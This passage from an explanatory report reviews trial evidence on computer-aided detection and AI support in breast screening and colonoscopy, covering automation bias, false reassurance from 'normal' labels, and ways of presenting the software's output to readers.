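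| | Adopters, before CAD | Adopters, with CAD | Never adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 83.7% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 89.2% |
| Women recalled | 10.1% | 13.2% | 11.2% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 | 14.3 |
| Invasive cancers found per 1,000 | 2.98 | 2.63 | 3.71 |
| DCIS found per 1,000 | 1.17 | 1.57 | 0.98 |

DCIS (ductal carcinoma in situ) consists of abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts, which may or may not become invasive cancer. The rises in recalls and biopsies were clear, but the changes in sensitivity and in the detection of DCIS and invasive cancer could have been due to chance. Only 156 women screened with CAD had cancer, and the researchers estimated that a study would need about 750,000 mammograms to measure an effect on sensitivity reliably.

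Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiologists pan study critical computer aided detection* reports that most of the profession rejected the findings. One reasonable objection is that the facilities that adopted CAD began with unusually low sensitivity and high specificity, so they might have moved towards the average even without it. This could explain the whole rise in sensitivity, which ended almost exactly at the level of the facilities that never adopted CAD, but not the fall in specificity, which ended well below theirs.

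Fenton's second study, in 2011, used data from the same consortium and some of the same years as the first, so it was not an independent check. MDedge's *CAD software does not improve mammogram accuracy* reports that the study covered more than 1.6 million film mammograms from 684,956 women at 90 facilities. Twenty-five of the facilities used CAD, for an average of 27.5 months. At those facilities, specificity fell from 91.9% to 91.4%, the recall rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%, and sensitivity did not change, according to NEJM Clinician. CAD also did not lead radiologists to find invasive cancers at a smaller size or earlier stage.

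The fall in specificity was only a sixth as large as in the first study. The seven early adopters may have been unusual, or radiologists may have become better at dismissing false marks. The smaller fall still meant that radiologists recalled more healthy women, with no measurable benefit.

### The 2015 study

Lehman and colleagues compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it between 2003 and 2009. The mammograms came from 323,973 women, and 271 radiologists at 66 facilities read them. The researchers counted 3,159 breast cancers diagnosed within a year of screening, or before the next screening if that came sooner.

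Of the radiologists, 82 always used CAD, 82 never did, and 107 used it for some mammograms but not others. The researchers also compared these 107 radiologists' performance with CAD to their own performance without it.

| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all radiologists | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity, all radiologists | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Sensitivity, the 107 who read both ways | 83.3% | 89.6% |
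| Specificity, the 107 who read both ways | 90.7% | 89.6% |

Across all radiologists, neither difference was statistically significant. The adjusted odds of catching a cancer with CAD were 0.81 times the odds without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.60 to 1.10. Compared with the 87.3% of cancers caught without CAD, that interval runs from a loss of about seven percentage points to a gain of about one. The study therefore couldn't determine whether CAD did harm, but unless something distorted the comparison, it ruled out a gain close to the eight points reported at the time of approval.

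The result also depends somewhat on the statistical model. In a second analysis of the 135 radiologists who had read at least one mammogram from a woman with cancer, sensitivity was 84.9% with CAD and 89.3% without, and overall accuracy was significantly lower with CAD.

Among the 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without CAD, the odds of catching a cancer were about half as high with CAD (odds ratio 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). This is the study's most worrying result, but it is based on few cases. These radiologists read only 45,990 mammograms without CAD. If cancer was as common in those as in the study's other unaided mammograms, there were about 226 cancers among them, and the radiologists missed about 24. At the sensitivity they had with CAD, they would have missed about 38, a difference of about 14 cancers.

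A general reluctance to recall women would explain little of the gap in sensitivity. Specificity was about one point higher with CAD, and in the signal detection model described earlier, a threshold shift that raised specificity by that much would lower sensitivity only from 89.6% to about 88.4%. The rest of the gap would have to come from worse discrimination, chance, or differences between the two sets of mammograms.

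Lehman and colleagues urged caution about this subgroup. In their manuscript's abstract they wrote that CAD "may result in missed cancers", but in the published abstract they wrote only that CAD does not improve accuracy. Imaging Technology News (2015) reported that Fenton concluded in an accompanying editorial that Medicare should stop paying for CAD.

### A British trial with a better result

The CADET II trial in England, led by Fiona Gilbert, tested whether one reader with CAD could replace the usual two readers. The researchers randomly assigned 31,057 women at three centres to double reading, single reading with CAD, or both, in the ratio 1:1:28 (Gilbert and colleagues, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, 2008). The first two groups had only 12 and 8 cancers, too few to compare. The main result comes from the third group, in which staff read every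 woman's mammograms both ways.

Double reading found 199 of that group's 227 cancers, and one reader with CAD found 198. The recall rate was 3.4% with double reading and 3.9% with one reader and CAD. Arbitration may explain part of this difference, because a third reader or a pair of readers settled disagreements in double reading, while nobody could overrule a doubtful recall by the single reader.

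The two methods found nearly the same number of cancers, but they disagreed on many cases. *Mammographic features of breast cancers at single reading*, a follow-up published in 2010, reports that both methods recalled the woman in 170 of the 227 cases. Double reading therefore found 29 cancers that the reader with CAD missed, and missed 28 that the reader with CAD found. The 227 exclude cancers that both methods missed, so the true sensitivity of each was lower than 87%.

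CADET II had no group with a single reader working without CAD, so it didn't directly measure what CAD contributed. AuntMinnie's *NEJM study finds single reading with mammo CAD matches double reading* (2008) gives the usual gain from a second reader as 4% to 14%. If that range applied here, one unaided reader would have found roughly 175 to 191 of these cancers, and CAD would have added roughly seven to 23. This is indirect evidence that CAD can help when trained readers use it in a programme with low recall rates.

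The British trial contradicts the American studies less than it first appears to. The American studies tested whether adding CAD improved ordinary practice, where a single radiologist already read the films and recalled two or three times as many women as in the British trial. The British readers included radiographers and breast clinicians as well as radiologists, knew they were in a trial, and used a later version of the software than the clinics in Fenton's first study.

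### Could something other than CAD explain the American results?

Clinics were replacing film with digital images during the same years in which they adopted CAD, so comparing a clinic's results in 2002 and 2008 would mix the effects of the two changes. The switch to digital explains little within each study, because Fenton's 2011 study covered only film mammograms and the study by Lehman and colleagues covered only digital ones. It could explain some of the difference between the two studies' results.

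Differences between clinics and their patients are harder to remove. In the 2015 study, 73% of the women whose mammograms were read with CAD had last been screened about a year earlier, compared with 58% of the women whose mammograms were read without it. A recent screening will already have caught the easier cancers. In Fenton's first study, sensitivity was 77% for women screened 9 to 15 months earlier and 88% for those screened 21 to 27 months earlier. If those sensitivities applied to the two groups in the 2015 study, there would be a gap of nearly two percentage points even if CAD had no effect, about as large as the gap the researchers found.

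Lehman and colleagues adjusted for the time since the last mammogram, so this difference probably doesn't explain the gap, but it shows how easily a similar, unrecorded difference could produce one. Breast density, which makes cancers harder to see, was missing from the records of 40% of the women screened without CAD. The researchers also acknowledged that radiologists might have used CAD more often for difficult cases.

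Comparing radiologists with themselves doesn't completely solve this problem. Lehman and colleagues describe these radiologists as working at some sites with CAD and at others without it, so the patients, equipment and working conditions may also have differed. Half of the radiologists used CAD for at least 93% of their mammograms, and the few they read without it may have been unusual. CADET II avoided such differences by using both methods on the same mammograms.

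Many radiologists suspected that their colleagues were misusing CAD by going to the marks first instead of completing their own search. Carol Lee, who chaired the American College of Radiology's breast imaging commission, said in response to Fenton's first study that nobody knew how widespread this was. *Who could benefit the most from using a computer-aided detection system* (Jung, Kang and colleagues, 2014) describes a laboratory test that hints at such misuse. Twenty readers took an average of 104 minutes per 100 cases with CAD and 127 without, though completing a full reading and then checking the marks should take longer. However, each session mixed aided and unaided cases, and Jung and colleagues don't explain how they separated the times.

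If readers did look at the marks first, the results would still count against CAD, because relying on the marks in this way is automation bias and the studies of community practice measured CAD as radiologists actually used it. But better training or a different display might help in that case, which is a reason to record the order in which readers look.

The marks may also have been too frequent for radiologists to take seriously. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* reports that in a test of 19 radiologists, there were an average of 2.8 marks per case, with at least one on 82% of the cases without cancer. Lehman and colleagues calculated that even if CAD led radiologists to one extra cancer in every 1,000 women, they would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks to find it.

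Radiologists evidently dismissed nearly all of the false marks. In Fenton's first study, recalls rose by 31 per 1,000 mammograms after facilities adopted computer-aided detection. If each extra recall came from one false mark, and there were at least 2,000 false marks per 1,000 mammograms, radiologists rejected more than 98% of them. The rest were still enough to raise the recall rate by almost a third.

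### Did radiologists follow CAD or ignore it?

If radiologists had ignored CAD, their results with and without it would have been about the same. The overall figures in the 2015 study are close to this. Lehman and colleagues also cite a large reader study of digital mammograms which found that CAD neither helped nor harmed interpretation. But averages can also be similar because gains and losses cancel out, as the reanalysis of the earlier British reader study suggested.

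Two findings suggest that radiologists did not ignore CAD altogether. First, recalls rose in both of Fenton's studies, which suggests that readers acted on some false marks and so made errors of commission. Second, Lehman and colleagues found 1.2 cases of DCIS per 1,000 mammograms with CAD and 0.9 without, a statistically significant difference in the same direction as Fenton's first study. DCIS often appears as tiny specks of calcium, which the software marks best, so radiologists seem to have found more of what CAD was good at marking. In CADET II, the software marked every cancer of that kind.

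If CAD causes automation bias, radiologists who use it should find fewer of the cancers it is poor at marking. The evidence for this is weaker. In the 2015 study, sensitivity to invasive cancer was 82.1% with CAD and 85.0% without, a difference that could be due to chance. In CADET II, the software marked only half of the cancers that appeared as a distortion of the breast tissue, and two readers recalled more of these cancers than one reader with CAD did. False reassurance could explain this, but so could a second person being better than software at spotting distortions.

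Of the results from the clinics, the lower sensitivity of the 107 radiologists when they used CAD best fits automation bias, and CAD could not have caused it if they had ignored the software. Laboratory experiments make this explanation more credible, because readers in them missed more cancers when the software left those cancers unmarked. The size of the difference is also plausible. If CAD missed 12% of cancers, roughly its rate in CADET II, and readers' detection of those cancers fell by 32 percentage points, as in the eye-tracking study, overall sensitivity would fall by about four points before counting any extra cancers CAD helped readers find, compared with the observed difference of about six.

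That agreement is too loose to settle the matter, because so few cancers are involved and the sites may have differed considerably. The American studies give good evidence that CAD did not deliver the benefit clinics and insurers were paying for, but only suggestive evidence that it led radiologists to miss cancers.

The researchers compared readings with and without CAD but did not report whether the software had marked the cancers that radiologists missed, so more mammograms of the same kind would not have shown whether radiologists who used CAD did worse specifically on the cancers it left unmarked. The 2015 data included 375 cancers missed with CAD and 81 without it. The researchers could have answered this question by later running the software on the mammograms read without CAD and retrieving its original marks for the others.

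## Trials of AI in breast screening and colonoscopy

Researchers have tested newer AI systems more thoroughly than CAD, and the three main studies cover almost 600,000 women. These systems mark suspicious places and also score the whole examination. A screening programme can use the score for triage, to decide how many people examine the images. A wrongly low score can do harm by reassuring the person who reads the mammogram. It can also lead the programme to assign one reader instead of two, or none.

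### The MASAI trial

MASAI, in Sweden, was the first randomised trial of AI in a breast screening programme. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports its main results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to the usual reading by two radiologists without AI. They excluded 19 women from the analysis, leaving 53,043 in the AI group and 52,872 in the control group, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

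In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious findings for the radiologists. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10. This arrangement reduced the number of readings by 44%.

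| | AI-supported reading | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031). It held across age groups and levels of breast density, and for invasive cancer but not for cancer in situ.

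### Did AI reduce interval cancers?

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is at most slightly worse than the old one. Researchers set the largest acceptable difference, called the margin, in advance. MASAI's margin was 20%, so AI-supported reading would pass if the trial could rule out a rise of 20% or more in interval cancers.

The rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the other group (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end of the interval is below 1.20, so AI-supported reading narrowly met the 20% non-inferiority margin, but it would have missed a margin of 15%.

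The widely quoted claim that AI reduced interval cancers by 12% also comes from the ratio of 0.88. That ratio does not establish a reduction of any size, because its confidence interval includes 1, running from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. If AI support made no difference, about 41% of such trials would still show a gap at least this large by chance. In absolute terms, The ASCO Post's figures amount to 21 fewer interval cancers per 100,000 women, with a confidence interval from 70 fewer to 28 more.

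Gommers and colleagues wrote that the MASAI trial "was not powered to show superiority", as quoted in Hall's *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (2026). To have an 80% chance of confirming a true fall from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000, a trial would need roughly 590,000 women in each group, about eleven times as many as MASAI had. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* nevertheless announced "Fewer missed cancer cases". In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), the radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez called the 12% reduction a clinically relevant improvement.

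The differences in types of interval cancer are also uncertain. The AI group had 43 invasive interval cancers of more aggressive subtypes, compared with 59 in the other group, which press reports described as a 27% reduction. A gap that large would occur by chance about one time in nine, and this was one of several comparisons that the researchers presented only as descriptive.

Programmes short of radiologists can take some confidence from the trial, because 44% less reading did not raise interval cancers by a fifth. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, takes roughly this view. The panel calls the 12% fall in interval cancers nonsignificant but still expects AI-supported reading to have a role in screening.

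### What interval cancers measure

A trial that counts only the cancers found at screening can't show how many the readers missed. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, give an imperfect count of misses. Some weren't visible at the earlier screening, and some missed cancers grow slowly, cause no symptoms, and are found at the next screening, so they aren't counted as interval cancers.

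This affects the sensitivity figures, because the researchers calculate sensitivity as:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other group. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening, but only 11 fewer interval cancers. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as the other group did, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%, so about two thirds of the improvement in sensitivity did not depend on a fall in interval cancers.

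The two kinds together total about 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other, although random assignment should have made the true numbers similar. Chance may explain part of the difference. AI probably found some of the extra cancers one screening round earlier than standard reading would have. Others might never have caused harm, and finding those is overdiagnosis. Results from the next round would help tell these explanations apart, since earlier diagnosis should leave fewer cancers to find then, but MASAI covered only one round. *Early Results of Using AI in Mammography Screening for Breast Cancer* notes that no study has yet shown that AI in screening improves survival.

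AI systems also have trouble with the cancers that readers miss. *Performance across different versions* compared the version of Transpara used in MASAI with a newer one on past mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to more of the screen-detected cancers (93.5%, up from 87.1%), but not to more of the interval cancers, which readers had missed (44.5%, compared with 45.0%).

AI can give a mammogram a high score and still mark the wrong place. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* examined 46 interval cancers from tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that produces a stack of thin image slices. The AI marked the correct place in 16 and only a wrong place in 11. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* found that the software located only 3 of 18 interval cancers in women with earlier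 breast surgery or biopsy clips.

Under MASAI's rules, two readers would examine about half of the cancers that readers miss without AI, possibly with a helpful AI mark, while the other half would get a lower AI score and only one reader. The trial's total combines AI's effects on both groups.

### The PRAIM study in Germany

PRAIM followed 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites from July 2021 to February 2023. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes two functions of the software, made by the company Vara. The first tagged the least suspicious 57% of examinations as "normal" in the radiologist's list of cases. The second was a safety net for the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist judged one of these examinations unsuspicious, the software showed an alert with the suspicious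 area marked, and the radiologist could accept or reject it.

Two radiologists read every mammogram, and each chose case by case whether to use the AI software. An examination went into the AI group if at least one radiologist used the software. In 59% of that group, only one radiologist used it, so the other offered some protection against a misleading "normal" tag.

After statistical adjustment, readers found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were about equal, at 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000. Many of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), which rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. Invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, a difference that could be due to chance.

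The adjustment matters a great deal. Without it, detection was 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without, and the AI group had the higher recall rate (44.5 against 38.4). It was needed because some radiologists went through the "normal" cases in the AI software and then switched to their usual software for the rest. They had practical reasons, since the AI software at first lacked a zoom function that helps with suspicious images. This moved healthy women into the AI group and women with cancer into the control group. Eisemann and colleagues learned of the habit during data collection and had to change their analysis plan.

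The analysis used overlap weighting. A model first estimates how likely each examination was to end up in the AI group, given who read it and whether the software had tagged it "normal". Each examination is then weighted by its estimated probability of having been in the other group. If a pair of readers used AI for 90% of their "normal" cases, each of those counts for 0.1, while each one they read without AI counts for 0.9. Relative to their number, cases that were about equally likely to fall in either group therefore influence the result most.

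A rough check supports the direction of the result. Among examinations that the AI had not tagged "normal", readers found 15.7 cancers per 1,000 in the AI group and 12.5 in the control group. The researchers also tested their method with a pretend intervention that should have had no effect, and obtained a difference of 0.8% (−9.9% to 11.6%). This small difference is reassuring, but an undetected bias of several percentage points remains possible. Several of the researchers, including one of the two joint first authors, worked for Vara.

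### Cancers among the cases tagged "normal"

The software analysed every mammogram in PRAIM, including those that both radiologists read without it. This allows a comparison of how readers handled cases the software classified as normal, with and without its help. The rates below are unadjusted and come from the published counts.

| Cases the AI rated normal | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
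| Examinations | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Women recalled, per 1,000 | 12.3 | 10.8 |
| Biopsies, per 10,000 | 5.3 | 8.0 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found, per 10,000 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

Readers in the AI group found cancer in these cases about half as often as readers in the control group. At the control group's rate, they would have found 36 cancers instead of 20. False reassurance would produce such a gap, and this is the most direct sign of it so far in a working screening programme.

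This is still weak evidence. With only 45 cancers in total, chance would produce a difference this large about one time in 16. Radiologists also chose which cases to read with AI, so the groups may have differed in other ways. And if the "normal" tag made readers less suspicious, they should have recalled fewer of these women, but they recalled slightly more. The doctors who examined the recalled women ordered fewer biopsies, perhaps because the women recalled in the AI group had fainter findings or because the tag also influenced the later examination. Eisemann and colleagues do not discuss the comparison.

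Even if the gap is real, it amounts to about 16 cancers. Radiologists in the AI group found 204 cancers after accepting a safety-net alert. The researchers say readers would otherwise have missed all 204, though the second reader might have caught some.

None of these figures include cancers that everyone missed. Eisemann and colleagues planned to follow the women for two to three years to count interval cancers. Until those results appear, nobody can say how many women with a "normal" tag had a cancer that neither reader saw.

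Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on cases tagged "normal", 30 seconds on cases with neither a tag nor an alert, and 99 seconds on safety-net cases. These times don't show whether the tag made radiologists less careful, because normal mammograms are quicker to read anyway and the researchers could not measure reading times in the control group.

### A Spanish trial with no human reader for low-risk cases

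A trial in Córdoba tested a strategy that left low-risk examinations unread by radiologists. Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues published it in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026, and OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes it in detail. The trial included 31,301 women and applied two strategies to each woman's images. In one, two radiologists read the images as usual, without AI. In the other, the AI system Transpara classified examinations that scored 1 to 7 as normal with no human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support.

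| | Standard reading | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Individual readings | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Cancers found, per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |

With the AI strategy, cancer detection rose by 15.2% and recalls by 14.8%. The strategy was superior on detection but failed the non-inferiority test on recalls because the increase exceeded the researchers' 5% margin. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports that recalls passed, which is impossible under that margin. The increases occurred in ordinary digital mammography, while both rates stayed about the same in tomosynthesis.

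Both strategies found 174 of the cancers, only the AI strategy found another 54, and only standard reading found another 24. Of those 24, the AI had rated 11 as low risk, so nobody read them under the AI strategy. Most were subtle, and nine were in tomosynthesis examinations.

Two radiologists with AI support read and passed the other 13 cancers, which two radiologists without AI had caught. These are as relevant to false reassurance as the 11 unread ones. But pairs of readers often disagree about difficult cancers, so some of the 13 discrepancies, and some of the 54, would probably have occurred without any influence from the AI. Identifying the misses that the AI did influence would require knowing whether it had marked the right place in each of the 13 cases.

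Using both strategies on every woman made the comparison precise and protected the women, because either strategy could lead to a recall. But the trial could not compare interval cancers between the strategies, because when one strategy missed a cancer and the other found it, the woman was treated and the cancer never became an interval cancer.

### Colonoscopy

In AI-assisted colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the bowel while software draws boxes around suspected polyps on the live video. The software can't mark a polyp that stays hidden behind a fold, so the absence of boxes isn't evidence that the parts of the bowel the doctor hasn't inspected are free of polyps.

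Sánchez considers the evidence that AI helps strongest in colonoscopy and breast screening, because both have randomised trials. In a 2023 meta-analysis of 21 randomised colonoscopy trials, Hassan and colleagues found that doctors detected at least one adenoma (a polyp that can turn into cancer) in 44% of patients with AI and 36% without it. They found no clear increase in the detection of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer.

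Results from routine practice are less consistent. Ladabaum and colleagues, also in 2023, found no improvement when an American hospital simply gave its doctors the software. Doctors in a trial know that researchers are counting their polyps, so they may use the software more attentively than usual. Comparisons over time in routine practice can also be unreliable, for example if doctors lose some of their unaided skill.

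Guideline panels have reached different conclusions from much the same evidence. In 2025 the American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation for or against AI software for colonoscopy, while a panel writing in the *BMJ* suggested not using it routinely. Finding more small polyps leads to more removals and follow-up colonoscopies, but no trial has shown that it prevents many cancers.

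A detection rate also can't show what doctors missed. In some trials, doctors therefore examine each patient twice in a row, once with the software and once without, and count the polyps found only the second time. This measures misses far sooner than waiting for cancers to develop. To test for false reassurance, researchers would also need to record which missed polyps the software had not marked.

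### How a good average can hide misled readers

As in the British CAD trial, an average can hide losses on the cancers that the software misses, even when the average shows a gain as large as MASAI's. Suppose AI raised readers' detection by 12 percentage points on the 80% of cancers it flagged and lowered it by 15 points on the rest. Overall sensitivity would still rise by 6.6 points, about as much as in MASAI.

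MASAI's researchers could look for such harm by running Transpara on the control group's stored mammograms, then comparing interval cancers between the two arms among women with low scores. Because the trial was randomised, these women should be similar in both arms.

The comparison would have two limitations. If about 55% of interval cancers score below 10, the control group had roughly 51 of them, and an increase of a quarter, to 64, could easily be due to chance. An increase might also come from the missing second reader rather than false reassurance, because low-scoring examinations in the AI group had one reader instead of two.

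A cleaner test would keep the number of readers the same and randomly hide the "normal" tag on half of the low-risk examinations. Any difference in the cancers found would then come from the tag. Because cancer is so rare in this group, the test would need about 260,000 low-risk examinations in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference like PRAIM's (1.3 against 2.3 per 10,000). If the AI tagged 57% of all mammograms as normal, that would require screening more than 900,000 women.

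*AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial of 700,000 women at 30 sites that tests whether AI can replace the second reader. Its results could provide much more evidence about rare misses than MASAI's if the researchers report them separately for the cancers that the AI rated low risk.

### Should people read what the AI calls normal?

One argument for leaving these examinations unread is that reading them finds few cancers. In the Spanish trial, standard reading of the 19,917 low-risk examinations took 39,834 individual readings and found 11 cancers, or one in about 3,600 readings. Across all examinations, it found one in about 316 readings. In PRAIM's control group, reading "normal" cases found one cancer in about 8,600 readings. At the 39 seconds that PRAIM's radiologists spent on an average "normal" case, finding each of these cancers would take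 very roughly 40 to 90 hours of reading.

Reading low-risk cases also leads to recalls. In PRAIM's control group, radiologists recalled 1,162 women whose mammograms the AI rated normal, and 25 of them had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues simulated leaving the "normal" cases in the AI group unread. Detection was still 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls were 15% lower. When radiologists read every case, detection was 17.6% higher.

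Supporters can add that the low-prevalence effect makes people a poor safeguard here, and that a quick look at a case already tagged "normal" may do little except make it seem that someone has checked it.

But PRAIM's readers did find 20 cancers in cases with that tag, so their reading had some value. The Spanish trial also made two changes at once, leaving low-risk examinations unread and giving readers AI support on the rest. The extra cancers came from the AI support, which a programme could provide while still having people read the low-risk examinations. That could have raised the total from 228 cancers to as many as 239, by including the 11 in the low-risk group. The trial therefore shows that the two changes together led to more cancers being found than standard reading did, but not that leaving examinations unread was harmless.

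Opponents also worry about failures that the trials did not include. An update or a new mammography machine could make the software miss a kind of cancer it used to catch. Radiologists might notice if they still read these cases, but otherwise the first sign may be a rise in interval cancers a year or two later. Elías-Cabot and colleagues recognise this risk and, in Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*, call for automated image-quality checks and continuous monitoring of the AI before any programme adopts their approach.

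In *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI* (Hall, 2026), the radiologist Wendie Berg praised MASAI but said that American patients and doctors are not yet ready for AI readings without a radiologist's oversight. A single radiologist usually reads each mammogram in the United States, so removing one reader would leave none.

Companies are already moving towards more independent AI. Vara's *Autonomous AI for European Breast Screening* advertises the company's software as certified to act as an independent second reader and quotes an endorsement saying that PRAIM demonstrates this use is safe. PRAIM did not test this use, because two people read every mammogram in the study. Less human reading was only simulated.

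Whether low-risk examinations should go unread depends largely on how a programme would use the time saved. If it is short of radiologists and would have them spend that time on suspicious cases, missing about one cancer in every 1,800 unread examinations, as in Spain, could be worthwhile. If it would simply employ fewer radiologists, those cancers would be missed only to save money. The Spanish figures also suggest that the case for leaving low-risk examinations unread is weaker for tomosynthesis than for ordinary mammography. Nine of the 11 unread cancers were in tomosynthesis examinations, where the AI strategy did not increase detection.

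## Choosing how the tool's output is shown and who decides

A screening programme that keeps people involved can still choose when they see the aid's output, how it is shown and which cases they read. Researchers have tested many such safeguards, but often on students or online workers rather than professionals. Most of the experiments measured how people handle wrong advice, and only some measured how they respond when the aid fails to mark something.

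### Searching before the marks appear

Under the FDA-approved procedure, radiologists see CAD's marks only after their own reading, so the marks can't influence their first judgement. The Warwick study *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* compared this order with showing the marks from the start. Twenty students without medical training learned to recognise cancerous masses, then judged 1,000 mammograms in each order. One mammogram in ten contained a cancer. The simulated CAD marked 60 of the 100 cancers correctly, marked only the wrong place on 20 and left the other 20 unmarked.

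The students missed 29% of the cancers when they saw the marks from the start and 21% when they searched first, with no significant change in false alarms. The improvement came from cancers on images with a misplaced mark. The order made no significant difference for cancers on images with no mark. But the students missed more of the correctly marked cancers when they searched first (11% against 6%), perhaps because they were reluctant to change their first answer.

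Whether searching first helps therefore depends on how often the aid is right. In this experiment, searching first lowered detection by 5 percentage points for correctly marked cancers and raised it by about 15 to 28 points for the rest, depending on how the published averages weight the three kinds of cancer. On those figures, searching first stops helping once the aid correctly marks more than about 75% to 85% of cancers. Some current software may be above that range. A programme could limit the loss on correctly marked cancers by sending a case to another reader whenever the first reader rejects a mark, but this takes more staff time.

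The experiment had no condition without CAD, so it can't show whether the students searched as carefully as they would have without it. The Warwick paper cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues which suggests that people search less carefully when they expect CAD. Participants looked at less of the image before CAD appeared than they did when they had no CAD.

In another experiment, students gave a first answer and then chose whether to see CAD's marks. They asked for the marks on only 34% of the images, and were not significantly more likely to ask when there was a cancer. They missed 32% of the cancers, compared with 26% when the marks appeared automatically, but their false alarm rate was 17%, compared with 30%. Many students were evidently rushing, since about 14% of the responses came within a fifth of a second. The analysis excluded those responses. Professionals might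 ask more often. Even so, a correct mark would be most useful to a reader who feels sure that an image is normal, and that reader has little reason to ask for it.

Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, defend using students in such experiments by citing evidence that clinicians and untrained people search images in similar ways. The results are therefore useful for choosing which designs to test on radiologists. But the percentages are not a forecast of how radiologists would perform, because students judging an image in a second or two have far less knowledge to weigh against the aid's output.

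### Warning people about the aid

Warnings are easy to add and might lead people to search beyond the marks. Researchers at Warwick tested them in 2023 in three experiments with 40 students each. A mild warning that CAD could cause people to miss a cancer if they used it wrongly made no difference to errors, compared with telling students that CAD was very helpful.

The researchers then used a much stronger warning. They told half the students that the marks were often wrong and to ignore them, and told the other half to use them. When half the images contained a cancer, the warned students missed fewer cancers on images with a misplaced mark and raised fewer false alarms, without missing significantly more of the correctly marked cancers. When only one image in ten contained a cancer, the warning still reduced false alarms but not misses.

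Neither version of the experiment showed that the warning helped students detect cancers on images with no marks. Students can act on the warning by discounting a mark, but on an unmarked image they can act on it only by searching the whole image more carefully. Correct marks probably still helped students despite the warning because, as Patterson and Kunar explain, conspicuous marks attract attention even when people intend to ignore them.

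No group received neutral instructions, so part of the difference may come from encouraging the comparison group to rely on CAD. A clinic that buys an aid also can't sensibly tell its staff to ignore it, so a realistic warning would be closer to the mild one, which didn't work.

### Marks, messages and "normal" labels

If conspicuous marks cause over-reliance by capturing attention, a written message beside the image might reduce it. Patterson and Kunar tested this with 152 students split into four groups. Each student judged 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained a cancer. The aid flagged 20 of the 30 cancers and a third of the normal images.

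Two groups saw a message only on flagged images, which read "Cancer Present" for one group and "Cancer Likely" for the other. The other two groups saw a message on every image, which read "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely" when the image was unflagged.

Even with the marks taken off the image, students overall still missed more of the unflagged cancers than of the flagged ones. The gap was wider when every image carried a message. Students who saw "Cancer Present" on suspected cases and no message on the others missed the fewest cancers, without raising more false alarms.

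This gives programmes a reason to avoid the "normal" label that the software in the German PRAIM study put on cases it had passed. The evidence is thin, though, because each student saw only ten cancers that the aid had missed, and there was no group without an aid. Oddly, the students who saw "Cancer Likely" only on suspected cases missed more of the flagged cancers than of the unflagged ones, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

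Softer wording has also had mixed results elsewhere. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research in which people were less likely to accept wrong answers that began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", though the effect depended on the exact phrasing. In the Warwick experiments, using "likely" instead of "present" did not reduce misses.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

A stricter version of searching first requires people to commit to an answer before they see the aid's advice. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick, habitual decisions and makes people think. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such steps on 199 online workers. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI system identified the right ingredient for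 75% of the meals.

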